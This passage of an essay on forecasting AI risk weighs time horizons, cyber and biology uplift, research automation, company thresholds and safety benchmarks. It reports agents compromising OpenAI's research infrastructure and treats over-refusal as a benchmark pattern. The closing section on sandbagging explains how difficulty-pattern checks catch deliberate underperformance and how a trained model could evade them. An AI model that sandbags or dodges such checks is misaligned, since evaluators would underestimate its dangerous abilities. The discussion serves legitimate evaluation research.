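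This matters for Naam's argument that extrapolated METR-style horizons at 80% success are far too long. Naam puts them at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The curve in *AI 2027* gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also estimates that the best system had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These last two ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, so the 16 minutes in the table is at least in the same range.

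The gap looks smaller at 50% success. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the October estimate of 2 hours 13 minutes, though the two figures may not describe the same model. Naam's conclusion that internal horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast also depends on using the 80% success threshold. That threshold suits someone who wants to delegate work without checking it, but the 50% figure is more relevant for an attacker who needs only one success.

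Differences in whose time is measured could also explain part of the gap. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the same repairs. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who knows the code, a task it rates at one hour might be a 5- to 18-hour task on METR's scale, which could account for much of a 33-fold difference. But OpenAI says only that the figure is the estimated time a human would take, so the classifier may instead be estimating a newcomer's time, in which case this would explain none of the difference.

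METR's agents also work alone until they finish or fail, whereas researchers can step in at any time. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Some of those agents would have failed without help, but others might have recovered if the researcher had waited. Counting only unaided successes treats both groups as failures. OpenAI also left out attempts whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and it isn't clear whether most of these succeeded or failed.

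OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. If they assign vaguer or less familiar tasks as agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than it would have on a fixed set of tasks. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. A shift from the first kind of task to the second could therefore lower the overall success rate even if every agent had improved.

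Dividing every METR horizon by 33 would therefore be a mistake. METR's figures are better evidence about self-contained tasks with checkable results, and breaking into a computer system is more like those tasks. The internal figures are better evidence about ordinary work inside these companies, which has unclear goals and depends on other people. Running a research programme is more like OpenAI's tasks.

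### Cyberattacks

Among dangerous fields, cybersecurity is where human completion time works best as a measure of difficulty. Attackers can often tell at once whether a step succeeded, they can practise on copies of the target's software, and the tasks need no physical skill. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. This is close to METR's original estimate of seven months for software tasks, though stronger systems have appeared since and later trends in software have been faster.

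The institute also graded cyber tasks by the experience they require. AI systems completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from around 10% in early 2024, and in 2025 one system completed a task that usually requires more than ten years' experience. Measuring difficulty only by how long a task takes a person ignores this experience, so a flaw that only a veteran could find in an hour would count as no harder than an hour of routine scanning.

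Events inside AI companies have since provided more direct evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. On August 7, it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities. That is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A real intrusion shows that a system can complete a whole sequence of steps, which a forecaster would otherwise have to infer from separate tasks.

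The difficulty of an attacker's task doesn't measure risk by itself, because it leaves out what defenders do. A network that staff watch closely is harder to attack than a practice target, and defenders can use the same AI systems to find and repair weaknesses first. If an AI system cuts the time to find a flaw from 40 hours to one for everyone, the effect on the number of successful attacks depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs.

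### Laboratory biology

Human time is a much poorer guide to biological risk, because laboratory work depends on manual skill. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus.

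Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The language-model group did better on most individual tasks, including growing cells (69% versus 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. A combined estimate suggested that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

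The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, since so few people in either group finished. It also used models from mid-2025, and better ones might give better advice. But the trial shows why a time horizon doesn't transfer to this work. Suppose an experienced technician can do a procedure in three hours. A language model might write correct instructions for it in a minute, while a novice who follows them spoils the sample every time by handling it poorly. The three hours measure neither the difficulty of the model's part nor the handling skill the novice lacks.

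Waiting time also makes difficulty hard to measure. A procedure can last two weeks but contain six hours of work, because cells may take days to grow. Recording two weeks would make the procedure look far harder than a day of difficult programming, while recording six hours would leave out the practice a person needs to do that work well.

A better measure for this field is the success rate of people with a stated level of training, with and without AI. Suppose 2% of novices succeed without AI and 6% succeed with it. AI then adds four percentage points, which researchers can multiply by the number of people likely to try to estimate how many more would succeed. Such trials are slow and expensive, and each result applies to the AI systems available that year. To make forecasts, researchers would have to repeat the same trial with successive systems, as METR does with software tasks.

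### Automated AI research

An AI system that could do AI research might speed up the development of every other dangerous capability. Much of that research is software work, so time horizons apply to part of it. The rest depends on judgment, such as deciding which of ten experiments to run on the available computers. A researcher may decide in five minutes and learn only months later whether the choice was right. The decision is a very short task in human time, yet the systems METR tested did worse on tasks requiring judgment than on far longer coding tasks.

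OpenAI sorts AI research into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It reports that agents did more of each between January and August 2026, but that high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. People still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue.

Slow parts of research can limit overall progress even if agents do the rest very quickly. Suppose agents make 60% of research work ten times as fast and leave the other 40%, mostly judgment, unchanged. The same research then takes 46% of the original time, so overall progress is 2.2 times as fast. Making the automated part a hundred times as fast would raise this only to about 2.5. A rise in time horizons from a day to a month could therefore change the pace of research less than a small improvement in judgment would.

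Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Agents were automating some components, but people remained involved. METR found acceleration at Anthropic, but Google and Anthropic release different kinds of data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference in findings reflects a real difference between the companies.

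Forecasters also can't assume that faster progress in coding means faster progress on tasks that require judgment. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but notes that these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and companies have deliberately trained their models. It warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

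### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies' safety frameworks specify which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. They mostly describe these capabilities by comparison with people, but seldom by how many hours a task would take a person. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "high" level for self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

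Forecasting when a system will cross such a threshold requires turning the description of a person into a set of tasks. An entry-level researcher fixes small bugs in minutes, runs experiments for days and learns over months which questions are worth asking. A system with a one-week time horizon might do most of the individual tasks and still be unable to replace the researcher. Two forecasters who agree about time horizons could easily disagree by a year about when a system will cross the threshold, depending on which tasks they consider essential.

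Stating a goal in human time doesn't remove the problem unless the goal also includes a success rate. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October curve above to a task of three working days gives a 17% chance of unaided success. That is consistent with OpenAI's claim, but a much weaker system would be too, because the definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate.

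Biological thresholds usually concern what AI adds to a person's abilities. A model reaches OpenAI's "high" level for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create known threats, compared with what they could do using 2021 tools. A randomised trial can test something close to this directly, without a scale of difficulty. The "critical" level for cybersecurity refers to attacks on well-defended systems without human help, so a tester can check whether a model can carry out such attacks.

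The most useful thresholds for forecasting would state the tasks, a success rate, the help allowed and a cost. For example, a threshold could require a system to complete half of twenty specified intrusion exercises without help, for under $10,000 each. People can test this today and plot the results over several years. It covers less than a description of a dangerous attacker, but two forecasters using it would be predicting the same event.

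### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most safety benchmarks measure whether a model behaves safely, not whether it could do harm, which limits their use in forecasting danger. In an August 2026 study of eight benchmarks by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the "correct" answer to some items is a refusal to help with a harmful request. Such an item counts as difficult if models rarely refuse it. It may ask for something trivial, such as an insulting poem, and a model that refuses may be able to write it.

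Behaviour didn't fit on a single scale either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's score on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller set of tendencies behind the scores. One general "safety" factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and found that the first two were almost unrelated.

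Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.77 and −0.67. A company could raise its model's average on the first two by making it refuse more requests of all kinds, so a rising average wouldn't show that the model had become better at recognising harmful requests.

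Tendencies can change much faster than abilities. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, the models' estimated position on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 logits, and by as much as 3.94, although their training and knowledge were unchanged. The median change would raise an even chance of refusing to 84%. Forecasters therefore can't extrapolate from past refusal rates the way METR extrapolates from time horizons, because one new instruction could move a model further than a year of the trend.

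A model might deliberately do badly on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Difficulty estimates can help detect this, because a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of results, even if its total score looks normal. In one study, where models sandbagged by acting safer than usual, checking for unlikely patterns caught 90% of cases where models sandbagged only in their weakest category of harm and 97% of cases where a particular phrase triggered the sandbagging. It caught only 35% of cases where models sandbagged on every item, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher score. Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught 84% of these cases, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of cases of each kind.

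At those rates, the checks also wrongly flag one honest model in ten, and the models tested had been told to act differently rather than having learned a strategy for doing so. A model trained to evade the checks could fail the harder items and pass the easier ones, which would make it look like a weaker model. Comparison with earlier results wouldn't help with a new model, because it has none. A forecast that relies on low scores in a dangerous field should therefore also rely on evidence that the model was trying, such as its results after testers have trained it to do its best on similar tasks.
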